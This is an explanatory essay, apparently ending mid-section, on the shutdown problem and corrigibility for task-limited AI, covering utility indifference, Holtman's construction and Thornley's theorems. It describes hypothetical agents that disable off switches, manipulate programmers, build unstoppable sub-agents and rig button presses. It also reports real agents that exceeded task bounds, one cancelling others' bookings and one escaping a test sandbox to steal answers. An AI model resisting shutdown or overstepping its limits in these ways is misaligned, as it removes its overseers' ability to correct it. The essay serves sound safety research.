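# What Impossibility Results on the Shutdown Problem Imply for Task-Limited AI

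## Task-limited AI, value loading and the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when people press its off switch, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) stated the problem formally. Philosophers and computer scientists have since proved several theorems about it. Most are discouraging because they show that agents that meet natural-looking conditions of rationality tend to have reasons to interfere with the switch.

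The shutdown problem matters mainly because a popular plan for advanced AI depends on solving it. Nobody knows how to teach a machine everything people value, so under this plan developers would build a system that does one bounded job under human direction and then stops. They would count on being able to correct it when something goes wrong. A theorem that capable agents resist correction threatens this plan in particular.

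### Sovereigns and genies

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AIs into "castes". An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range aims, though even an AI that did an office job without supervision would count. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the castes by how goal-directed the machine is and how much ongoing control people have over it. It treats the two as rough substitutes, since a machine that people direct less has to direct itself more.

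A sovereign AI, as the term is used here, acts on its own judgement over an open-ended range of matters. Its makers do not plan to correct it, and they intend its judgement to prevail when it conflicts with theirs. It therefore needs, from the start, goals that match human values well enough for people to trust it without correction. Bostrom called the task of giving an AI such goals the value-loading problem. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language contains the word, so the programmer has to define it. Any other human ideas used in the definition, such as contentment or flourishing, need definitions too, all the way down to operations on a computer's memory. Happiness is also just one of the things people care about. Waiting until the AI is clever enough to grasp what its makers meant does not solve the problem, because by then it may be clever enough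 to resist a change to its goals.

A task-limited AI, the modest alternative, carries out a bounded task under human direction and then stops, with limits on its side effects. The best-known statement of the idea is *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine whose abilities are roughly as broad as a human's or broader.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the institute's researchers, was a main contributor to the wiki. The system the article describes follows a series of human orders, each of which must be achievable with limited effort. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of an order to paint all cars pink. A good task-limited AI paints the cars without going on, as a bad one would, to turn everything within its reach into pink cars.

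Building a task-limited AI might be easier than value loading, mainly because describing how to do one task safely could be simpler than describing everything that matters. It is hard to specify how a machine should cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm, but probably less hard than writing down all of human value. The machine can also stop and ask its users when an order is ambiguous, provided it notices the ambiguity, and it does not need to be as powerful as possible. However, Yudkowsky cautions in *Limited AGI* that limits on power are harder to impose than they look. More resources and ability help with nearly every task, so a designer has to remove the incentive to acquire them in many places.

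Participants in this debate agree that the task-limited route is difficult. Arbital describes the gain as a reduction in difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also lists a drawback, which is that whoever gives the orders holds a great deal of power for as long as the machine runs, whereas the makers of a sovereign AI are tempted to misuse their power mainly while they are building it.

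Bostrom was less convinced by the distinction between genies and sovereigns. A sovereign whose final goal was to follow the spirit of the commands people would have given a genie would behave much like a genie. Bostrom also thought the obvious safety advantage of a genie, that its users can tell it to stop, was largely illusory, for a reason that already contains most of the shutdown problem. The order to stop works when the failure is benign, but if carrying out the current command has become the genie's final goal, it will disregard the order.

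Present-day systems show why being able to stop a machine is so important. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. It also describes an unreleased OpenAI model that, when the company set it a hacking test, left its isolated test environment and broke into another company to steal the answers. Both systems completed bounded tasks, but the bounds on the tasks did not limit the means they used. These cases provide little evidence about whether the systems would have resisted an off switch, but they make it hard to argue that a small enough task makes the switch unnecessary.

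### A little decision theory

Stating the difficulty exactly requires a few terms, whose definitions use words such as "prefers" and "believes" as shorthand. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley notes, a system only has to act as if it had preferences and beliefs for these words to apply, the way a chess program acts as if it valued rooks above knights.

An *expected utility maximiser* scores every outcome with a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. For an action $a$, that average is

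$$E[U; a] = \sum_o p(o; a)\, U(o),$$

where $p(o; a)$ is the probability the agent gives to outcome $o$ if it takes the action. Imagine an agent whose utility is the number of facts it discovers. One archive will yield 10 facts for certain. Another will yield 30 with probability one half and otherwise none, for an average of 15. The agent searches the second archive. Doubling every score, or adding the same constant to all of them, would change none of its choices.

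A *trajectory* is a full sequence of states and actions from the agent's start to its end. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, writes a trajectory as a list when all that matters is how well the agent does at each step. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ is a trajectory in which the agent discovers 6 facts at the first step and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third because someone pressed the button.

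A *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories, based on the agent's beliefs. If the fact-finding agent thinks there is a 30% chance of a press at the third step, and expects to find 4 more facts and finish the job naturally if no press comes, it faces a lottery with probability 0.3 on ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ and 0.7 on ⟨6, 2, 4⟩. The real chance of a press may be quite different, but the agent acts on the chance it believes in, which is one reason people could change its behaviour by changing its beliefs.

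The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how patient the agent is. The agent multiplies a future reward by this factor once for each step until the reward arrives. With a factor of 0.9, ten facts two steps away are worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 facts now. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth 2.5, so the agent would rather have three facts now. The closer the factor is to 1, the more patient the agent, and a very impatient agent is not much use for any job that needs preparation.

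### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It expects to make 100 more if it keeps running, but it estimates a 20% chance that someone will press its off switch before it makes any of them. Disabling the switch would take time in which it could make 5 clips. It expects 0.8 × 100 = 80 clips if it leaves the switch alone and 100 − 5 = 95 if it disables it, so it disables the switch.

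That calculation doesn't include a desire to survive. Arbital's *Utility indifference* makes the same point about an agent that produces paperclips or smiles, which resists being switched off only because it expects to produce fewer of them once it is off. The same reasoning applies to an agent that produces facts or cured patients. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and fetching coffee is about as bounded as a task can be.

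The reasoning also applies to changing an agent's goal. Soares and colleagues consider an agent whose programmers gave it a utility function $U$ but meant to give it $U^*$. If they replace $U$ with $U^*$, the agent's later actions will serve $U^*$ and will probably score badly by $U$. Because the agent now judges its options by $U$, it has a reason to prevent the change, even if it fully understands what the programmers intended.

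Writing a shutdown routine into the code works for simple systems. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't represent the fact that people can turn it off and couldn't stop them if it did. The routine becomes unreliable when agents can consider disabling it, blocking the button, persuading their programmers not to press it, or building other agents that have no button. If such an agent can edit its own code and its goal still counts only paperclips, the shutdown routine lowers the count, so the agent has a reason to delete it. A designer therefore has to change what the agent prefers, not only what its code does when the button is pressed.

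This rough argument about defaults shows that an agent has a reason to resist shutdown, but not that the reason always outweighs the drawbacks. If disabling the switch used up 25 clips instead of 5, the paperclip machine would expect 75 clips from doing so and would leave the switch alone. Thornley's theorems are meant to settle whether such incentives survive realistic drawbacks. The argument also applies to "almost any goal" rather than every goal, since an agent that preferred being off would have an incentive to be shut down.

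### Corrigibility, and a smaller problem inside it

The general property that designers want here is corrigibility, a tolerance of correction, or better still a willingness to help with it, that involves no deceiving or manipulating of the people who do the correcting. Soares and colleagues require at least four things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
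2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them, even though most utility functions would give it a reason to.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself and creates new subsystems, so that any new agent it builds is corrigible too.

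They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to resist shutdown, which is a stronger requirement than good behaviour enforced by safeguards. A designer who builds an agent with that incentive, and then blocks each way of acting on it, is betting on having thought of every way that a cleverer machine might find. They compare this to repairing a toaster that burns the bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil, which would not be a sensible repair.

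That is a lot to formalise at once, so they started with the off switch, which they describe as corrigibility "in miniature", since turning a machine off is the crudest way to correct it. The button is a model simple enough to prove things about, and they did not expect advanced AI to have a literal one.

Thornley states the problem as designing a powerful agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the press, and (3) otherwise pursues goals competently. The second condition includes "cause" because an agent that would rather be off might do damage on purpose so that people press the button. The third rules out trivial solutions, since an agent that does nothing meets the first two. It also matters in practice because, if researchers can offer only useless agents that are safe to switch off, developers may well choose to build useful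 ones without that safety.

The three clauses leave out much of corrigibility. An agent could notice that its button's wiring was corroding, say nothing, and still satisfy all three, because it made no attempt to prevent a press. It could obey the button but resist every attempt to edit its goals. It could also write a helper program that ignores the button because that program was quicker to write. This would count as interference under the second clause only if the agent did it to escape shutdown. The 2015 paper's five requirements for an off-switch design include one about successors, so Thornley's version is narrower than even the original shutdown problem.

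The narrowness of the shutdown problem helps anyone proving negative results, because any obstacle to meeting its three clauses is also an obstacle to full corrigibility. The reverse does not hold. A design that met all three clauses would still need to accept modification, keep its safety equipment working and build correctable successors before it could fill its role in the task-limited plan.

By 2015 Soares and colleagues had found no design that met their requirements. In 2024 Thornley examined the conditions behind the newer theorems and found none that a designer could clearly give up while keeping the agent both useful and safe to switch off. These findings are a problem for the task-limited plan, which was attractive because it replaced one enormous problem with some smaller ones. In the discussion beneath Arbital's article, a defender of the plan thought it more likely than not that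 a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious, task-limited machine. But the same person gave some probability to the view that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, and to go on doing it as it changes itself. In that case, moving from the task-limited machine to the sovereign might add only 1% to the work. An off switch is about as simple a thing as anyone could specify, so if even that remains unsolved, it is unclear whether the task-limited design saves any work.

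## Indifference to being shut down

An agent that expects the same utility whether or not someone presses its off switch has no reason to interfere with the switch. The first formal proposals for solving the shutdown problem built on this idea, which is attractive because it leaves the agent's main goal unchanged. If designers could make any agent indifferent in this way, even one whose goals they did not fully understand, they could make a task-limited AI correctable with far less work than value loading would take.

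Soares and colleagues worked out where the idea succeeds and fails. Three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a first version of their results that October. The fourth, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed indifference in 2010.

### A model with one button

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, $a_1$. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did, $o$. The agent then takes a second action, $a_2$. It maximises expected utility and assigns a probability to each observation given each first action. It picks the second action with the highest utility given what it has observed, and it picks the first action with that later choice in mind.

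The programmers have two utility functions. The normal one, $U_N$, is a first attempt at writing down what they want, and they want a button because they don't trust it. The other, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. (Soares and colleagues simply assume that somebody can write $U_S$, though they regard defining a safe shutdown as a hard problem of its own.) The task is to combine the two into a single function $U$ that meets five requirements:

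1. $U$ gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. $U$ gives it no reason to press the button itself or cause a press in some other way.
4. $U$ gives it a reason to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

Researchers still use this list. Nayebi (2026), for example, restates all five requirements in a workshop paper on machine ethics.

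### Why a fixed payoff for shutdown fails

The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if the button is not pressed and $U_S$ if it is. Let $U_S$ assign a fixed utility $c$ to shutting down after a press and a lower utility to carrying on. The agent then shuts down when the programmers press the button, so the first requirement is easy to meet. Choosing $c$ is harder. If $U_S$ were the agent's only utility function, the size of $c$ would not matter, but here the agent compares $c$ with the utility it could get under $U_N$.

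Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. It can do its job (the default), or spend some effort making a press of the shutdown button less likely or more likely.

| First action | Value by $U_N$ if no press comes | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | $5 + 0.5c$ |
| Prevent the press | 9 | 0.1 | $8.1 + 0.1c$ |
| Cause the press | 9 | 0.9 | $0.9 + 0.9c$ |

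If shutdown is worth $c = 5$, the default is worth 7.5 and prevention is worth 8.6, so the agent prevents the press, as it does whenever $c$ is below 7.75. If $c = 12$, the default is worth 11 and causing the press is worth 11.7, so the agent causes it, as it does whenever $c$ is above 10.25. Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper generalizes the first result. For any action that is worse than the default by $U_N$ and makes a press less likely, there is a threshold for $c$ below which the agent prefers that action to the default. Theorem 2 generalizes the second result. If the action is worse by $U_N$ but makes a press more likely, there is a threshold above which the agent prefers it.

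Soares and colleagues thought the second failure could be very dangerous, since the agent might do damage to get itself shut down. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends building AI that wants to be shut down and argues that this problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought.

The agent leaves the button alone when $c$ is between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range shrinks if the agent can manipulate the programmers with less loss of $U_N$. If manipulation in either direction lowers $U_N$ by $k$ units instead of 1, the safe values of $c$ run from $10 - 2.25k$ to $10 + 0.25k$. When $k$ is 0.1, for example, they run from 9.775 to 10.025. (The range extends further below 10 than above it because the agent loses the $k$ units only if the button isn't pressed, and an agent that causes a press seldom loses them.) A more capable agent will presumably find ways to influence people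 that lower $U_N$ less, and as $k$ approaches zero, the only safe payoff is exactly 10, the value of doing the job without interruption.

Programmers are unlikely to know in advance which shutdown payoff would make an agent indifferent, and that payoff would change with the agent's circumstances. An agent that starts out indifferent might win a lottery and then have more to lose from a shutdown. After a run of bad luck, it might prefer the shutdown payoff to continuing to run.

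### The correcting term

Utility indifference gets round this by having the agent work out the balance itself. It adds a correcting term, $f(a_1)$, to the utility of shutting down:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if there is no press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if there is a press}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1]$$

The first part of $f$ adds the value the agent would have expected without a press. The second part subtracts the value it expects from $U_S$ after one. Suppose shutting down is worth 3 under $U_S$ in the example above. For the default action, the correcting term is $10 - 3 = 7$, so the agent expects 10 with or without a press. For either kind of manipulation, the term is $9 - 3 = 6$, so the agent expects 9 in both cases. The chance of a press no longer affects the comparison, and the agent chooses the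 default action.

The term $f$ adds the same amount to the utility of every final action, so it doesn't change the agent's ranking of them. The definition is therefore not circular, even though $f$ depends on what the agent will do at the last step, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$. For the same reason, an agent that sees the button pressed acts exactly as if $U_S$ were its only utility function, which is Theorem 3.

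Theorem 4 is the central result. If there is a press, the agent's expected utility is

$$E[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1]+E[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1]=E[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1],$$

which is also what it expects if there is no press. So the agent ranks its first actions by how well they do on $U_N$ in the case where no press comes, and it will not pay any cost, however small, just to change the chance of a press. Theorem 5 restates this as a prediction about behaviour: until it observes a press, the agent acts exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser that believes no press will come.

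The programmers don't need to understand $U_N$ to use this construction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, treat this as a defining feature of such methods, which people could apply to a reward function too complex for them to follow. They also expect the indifference to last even if the agent becomes much more capable than its controllers. The correcting term would be a strong argument for the task-limited plan if it had no side effects, but Soares and colleagues found two.

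### No reason to stay stoppable

The first side effect concerns what the agent builds. In their example, an agent starting a construction project must write the software for the heavy machinery. It can write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but this takes a little time and computing power.

Suppose the project is worth 9.99 by $U_N$ with the halting routine and 10 without it. If the shutdown button is pressed, $U_S$ is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000,000 if they keep running. The agent leaves the routine out, even though $U_S$ favors it, because the correcting term cancels the penalty. Without the routine, that term is $10 - (-1{,}000{,}000) = 1{,}000{,}010$, so after a press the agent expects $-1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}010 = 10$. With the routine, it expects 9.99.

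Theorem 6 generalises the example. If one action is better than another by any amount $\varepsilon$ on $U_N$, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is on $U_S$ when the button is pressed. The part of the correcting term that removes the incentive to cause a press also compensates the agent for any damage it does to its own ability to shut down. The agent doesn't seek to disable its off switch, but it won't give up even a little $U_N$ to keep the switch working as it acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its code. Since staying stoppable usually requires some such sacrifice, this version of indifference completely fails the requirement about successors.

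Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of $U_S$ and offers the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." It also shows that recalculating the correction over time doesn't help. If the agent's future versions will use a different correction, it disapproves of them. If its utility function already allows for the recalculation, it gets the refund. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a related fault in a cruder version, which gives an agent that shuts down the utility it would otherwise have expected, calculated once it has reached the point where people can press the button. An agent may still do better by never reaching that point, or by turning itself into an agent without a button.

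### The coin and the arm

The second side effect comes from acting as if no press will come. Suppose $U_N$ gives the agent 10 utils (units of utility) if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. By Theorem 4, it evaluates each option using only the cases without a press. If it watches, half of those cases are heads, so it expects 5 utils. If it builds the arm, every tails leads to a press, so all the cases without a press are heads and it expects 10 utils. It therefore builds the arm.

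The arm moves the bad result into the cases where the correcting term gives the agent as much utility as if things had gone well, without making heads any more likely. The same trick works at much longer odds. An agent could bet everything on a one-in-a-million outcome, arrange for the button to be pressed in all other cases, and expect as much utility as if it were certain to win. If it couldn't reach the button, it could commit to doing something destructive after any bad result, so that its programmers would shut it down. It would also have a reason to prevent the button from being pressed after good news. If it realised that people would shut it down on seeing a result with high $U_N$, it would want to change those people.

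So the agent breaks the second and third requirements because it cares which events go together with a press, even though it will not give up anything to change the overall chance of one. Soares and colleagues compared this with evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning, in which the agent asks what its action would bring about, might fix this failure, but they were less hopeful about the failure concerning successors.

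Other attempts to separate an agent's choices from the chance of a press have similar problems. Arbital describes an agent that gives a fixed weight of 75% to $U_N$ in worlds without a press and 25% to $U_S$ in worlds with one, whatever the real chances are. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, this agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every world without a press, and those worlds keep their 75% weight. By the same method, the agent could buy a lottery ticket and behave as though it had a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that requires the agent to choose an action that is best given the chance of a press that the action itself produces. In a simple form of the rule, there may be no such action, because each plan changes the chance that made it look best. Arbital suggests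 that their more careful version, which cuts the causal links leading to the button, might misbehave too.

### A conflict between two of the requirements

The failure with the construction machinery follows from a strict reading of the fifth requirement. A true $U_N$ maximiser would leave out the halting routine to gain 0.01, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until someone presses the button must leave it out too. An agent required to keep its successors stoppable must therefore give up some $U_N$. Soares and colleagues could not say how much, but they ruled out "at all costs", since an agent with that instruction might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down if asked.

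Their Theorem 6 covers only one way of combining $U_N$ and $U_S$, so it does not prove that the five requirements are inconsistent. They conclude that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of that form will work, and that a solution may mean abandoning utility maximisation altogether. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* goes further in one respect. It proves that an agent cannot robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition about sane bets, which restricts its preferences between actions that leave the event equally likely. The weak form appears to be necessary for any robust indifference, though not sufficient. If so, robust indifference may require some strange betting behaviour, and the coin and the arm are not just a quirk of one formula.

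### Armstrong's random event

Armstrong's own method differs from the one in the joint paper in an important detail, which is that it makes the AI indifferent to a chance event that decides whether the shutdown mechanism works. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to blow up an AI if it misbehaves. The AI would normally try to get control of the detonator first, and the proposed remedy is to make it indifferent to the event that decides whether the explosives go off. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the same arrangement with an off switch. The button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event almost always lets the signal through but has a tiny chance of blocking it. A correcting term makes the agent value these two outcomes equally.

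The 2010 report solves the problem of the coin and the arm by applying the correction separately to each history of the world up to the random event. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the signal almost certainly gets through. The agent then receives what it would have expected if the event had blocked the signal and the coin had still landed tails. It therefore expects 5 utils with or without the arm.

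The agent must not be able to influence the event. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. If the agent could predict with certainty that the signal would get through, its calculation would also involve dividing zero by zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke later used the word "unriggable" for events whose probability the agent can't change through any policy. A button press is riggable, so conditioning on it gives the agent a reason to manipulate it.

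Armstrong's 2015 paper extends the method from shutdown to any authorised change of goals. When a signal tells an agent with utility function $u$ to adopt $v$, its new utility function is

$$U = v - E(v\mid \text{change}) + E(u\mid \text{no change}) + C,$$

where $C$ collects the constants from earlier changes. Armstrong proved that such an agent maximises $u$ before the change and $v$ after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. It plans as though the change would never come, which can be wasteful. If it can increase $u$ by 5 now or by 8 later, it waits for the 8, even when it knows that it will have stopped caring about $u$ by then. It therefore gets neither.

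The two 2015 papers disagree about how much this version fixes, although Armstrong was an author of both. The joint paper says that it fixes the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour but still makes the agent take bad gambles. In his own paper, Armstrong concedes that the agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, or might build sub-agents without it, and suggests that a small tweak might help. He also accepts that the agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now, which he calls "a feature of the setup, not a bug". His account fits the formula better, because subtracting the expected value of $v$ compensates the agent for damage to $v$, just as the 2015 correcting term compensates it for damage to $U_S$. Armstrong noted that even with a plain off switch, an indifferent AI might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials, so designers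 would have to combine indifference with more active measures.

### Holtman's construction

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020, first version 2019), Holtman claims to meet all five requirements under stated conditions. The running example is an agent managing a car factory. A petrol car earns the agent a reward of 2 before people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The factory builds ten cars per time step, and people will press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent lobbies them, which reduces output by one car per step. In Holtman's simulations, an agent without a correcting term lobbied for a later press whenever lobbying had any effect. With the correcting term, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones without lobbying.

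Holtman's term is a one-off addition to the agent's reward when the button is pressed. It equals the value, from that moment, of continuing with the normal reward minus the value of pursuing the shutdown reward. Soares and colleagues calculated their term from one step earlier, before the coin landed. Holtman's agent has already won or lost the toss when the term is added, so a press cannot make up for a lost toss.

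Holtman also places the agent's reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or something else can change it. In the 2015 model the function is outside the world and nothing can change it, and Holtman attributes part of the negative result to that choice. Suppose an agent with an intact shutdown goal would earn 100 after a press, and an agent with a damaged goal would earn only 60 by the same measure. Holtman's adjustment to the reward subtracts 100 in both cases, because it is calculated for an intact goal. The agent therefore ends up with 0 if the goal is intact and −40 if it is damaged, so it has a reason to protect its shutdown goal as long as it thinks a press is possible.

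This does not protect the equipment that the agent would need after a press. If a fault will disable electric car production, even an agent with an intact shutdown goal would earn less, and the payment makes up the difference. In one simulation, the agent could have prevented such a fault by giving up one car, but it didn't. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which an intact shutdown agent could not reach a minimum score. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car. It was also no longer indifferent to building a second petrol line under a sub-agent that nobody could stop.

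The penalty resolves the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements by relaxing the fifth. Before anyone presses the shutdown button, the agent maximises its normal reward minus the penalty, which Holtman counts as an allowed exception. The designer must then decide how much ability to shut down is enough, a question Soares and colleagues left unanswered.

The fourth requirement also rests partly on an assumption. Suppose the agent builds a production line that makes only petrol engines, run by a sub-agent without a stop function. The shutdown reward counts finished cars, so the agent's goals don't penalize building that line. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer sub-agents that they can stop and redirect, because they will often be unsure what they will need later, and assumes that this preference is strong enough. That is plausible for many sub-agents, but it doesn't prove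 that the agent will keep everything it builds stoppable.

### What the conditions exclude

Holtman proves that the agent behaves normally before the shutdown button is pressed and follows the shutdown reward afterward, provided that three conditions hold. The first is that the agent's best available action always leaves its reward function intact. This excludes what Holtman calls hostile universes, such as one where an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring. In another, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correcting term. The simulated agent turned down four cars and accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, it took an offer of more than 5,000 cars to sway the agent. But a very large penalty might lead the agent to divert resources into protecting itself from giant meteorites, and an attacker could extort cars from it with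 a barely credible threat to tamper with its goals.

The second condition, that reward scores must not depend on which reward function the agent holds, is easy to satisfy. The third is that the physical world must not respond to which reward function is in the agent's processor. Holtman discovered why this matters after failing to complete the proof without it. The correcting term subtracts what a pure shutdown agent would achieve, but no such agent ever exists, because the real one always carries the combined function. The real agent can therefore build a device that would detect a pure shutdown agent and sabotage its work. The device is never triggered, but it lowers the amount subtracted and so raises the correcting term. In the simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier button press to receive the correcting term sooner. Holtman's redesigned version removes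 this incentive and needs only a form of the first condition.

Both versions still act as if no one will press the button. The simulated agent could foresee exactly when people would press it, yet it stopped production one step beforehand to build a faster petrol line that it never used. Holtman accepts this waste for the sake of safety.

Whether an agent meets the requirements not to prevent or cause a button press depends on how the button fits into the rest of its work. In a simulation where disabling the button had no effect on car production, the agent was indifferent between disabling it, pressing it and leaving it alone. When disabling or pressing the button raised production by 1%, the agent did so. *an objection to the shutdown problem* similarly argues that trade with outside agents can upset indifference, since even a small payment would give the agent a reason to prefer one option.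 Holtman's remedy is to make tampering harder. For example, the agent could need a steady supply of cryptographically signed messages from a control centre to keep using its normal reward, so it would have to break the encryption or attack the centre to disable the button.

The button-pressing arm needs the same remedy. Holtman simulated a gamble that came with an arm that took no resources to build and would press the button if the agent lost. Agents with the 2015 correcting term took the gamble at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, down to 30%. Holtman's agent considered only the odds, so it was indifferent to the gamble at 50% and took it at any higher probability. Taking the gamble still breaks the requirement not to cause a press. If Holtman's agent could make the same bet without the arm, and building the arm used up resources, it would leave the arm out.

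Because the agent gains nothing from the button press, even a small loss of utility from tampering is enough to deter it from tampering. With a fixed payoff for shutdown, that loss had to outweigh whatever the agent stood to gain. Designers would still have to ensure that tampering is never useful for some other reason, which is hard to guarantee for an agent that can build new tools and take apart old ones.

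## Three theorems on preferences, patience and the shutdown button

Thornley's three theorems, which appeared online in *Philosophical Studies* in June 2024, apply to any agent whose preferences meet a short list of conditions, even if no utility function could represent those preferences. Soares and colleagues proved their theorems about expected utility maximisers, so Thornley's make it harder for a designer to escape such results by building another kind of agent. His theorems also cover when an agent with a reason to tamper with its shutdown button will do so.

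Roughly, an agent that cares whether someone presses its shutdown button will try to influence the press. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually care, and if it is also patient enough to be useful, it will accept losses to gain that influence. To be sure that an agent won't tamper with the button, a designer therefore has to be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Philosophers have disputed whether several of these conditions are requirements of rationality, but that matters little to the designer, who needs to know whether a useful agent could violate a condition and whether violating it would make the button safe.

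### A choice between three actions

An agent *weakly prefers* lottery X to lottery Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. If it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, it *prefers* X to Y. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is *indifferent* between them. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a *preferential gap* between them. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available action.

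The First Theorem concerns what Thornley calls a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which the agent has three options: Prevent, Leave and Cause. The probabilities below are examples. Prevent only has to make a button press less likely than Leave does, and Cause only has to make it more likely.

| Action | What the agent does | Chance of a press |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | Leaves the button under human control | 0.5 |
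| Prevent | Tries to stop people pressing it | 0.1 |
| Cause | Tries to bring a press about | 0.9 |

Next, either someone presses the button and the agent shuts down at once, or nobody does and it carries on. The agent's choice affects only the odds of these two results, so tampering doesn't make either one worse for the agent. As before, these odds are the agent's own estimates.

This definition excludes innocent ways of making a button press less likely. A good assistant gives people less reason to switch it off by working well, and nobody would want to train that out of it. In a shutdown-influencing state there is no work to do, so any preference among the three actions must concern the button or tampering with it.

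### From a preference to an attempt

Call the lottery that the agent expects if it stays on $\text{On}$, and the one it expects after a press $\text{Off}$. By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers $\text{On}$ to $\text{Off}$ reliably chooses Prevent, and an agent that prefers $\text{Off}$ to $\text{On}$ reliably chooses Cause, provided that it meets six conditions:

1. *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
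2. *Backward Induction.* The agent thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and it judges its present actions by those predictions.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent does not mind, for its own sake, whether it has tried to tamper. It may still care a great deal whether anyone presses the button.
4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If the agent is indifferent between two prizes in a lottery, it doesn't care if some of the probability moves from one to the other.
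5. *Transitivity.* If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
6. *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a smaller one.

The proof starts with Backward Induction, which lets the agent treat its actions as gambles:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Prevent} &= 0.9\,\text{On}+0.1\,\text{Off}\\ \text{Leave} &= 0.5\,\text{On}+0.5\,\text{Off}\\ \text{Cause} &= 0.1\,\text{On}+0.9\,\text{Off}\end{aligned}$$

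A trajectory includes the agent's past actions, so staying on after trying to tamper with the button is not quite the same outcome as staying on after leaving it alone. Condition 3 makes the agent indifferent between trajectories that differ only in this way, condition 4 extends the indifference to lotteries over them, and Transitivity lets a preference carry over from one version to another. The agent can therefore treat $\text{On}$ as one outcome across all three lines, and $\text{Off}$ as another. If it prefers $\text{On}$ to $\text{Off}$, Better Chances implies that it prefers a 0.9 chance of $\text{On}$ to a 0.5 or a 0.1 chance, so it chooses Prevent. If it prefers $\text{Off}$, the ranking reverses and it chooses Cause.

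The strength of the preference makes no difference. An agent that expects to find one more fact by staying on chooses Prevent as reliably as one that expects to find a million, even if prevention lowers the chance of a button press only from 0.5 to 0.499. This happens because the model attaches no penalty to tampering, and it is the least realistic part of the result.

An agent with no preference between $\text{On}$ and $\text{Off}$ also has no preference among the three actions, again by Better Chances. The theorem then allows it to pick Prevent at random, but even a slight reason to leave the button alone could lead it to do that instead. So a designer would want the agent to lack a preference between $\text{On}$ and $\text{Off}$ as often as possible.

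### Why a useful agent is rarely neutral

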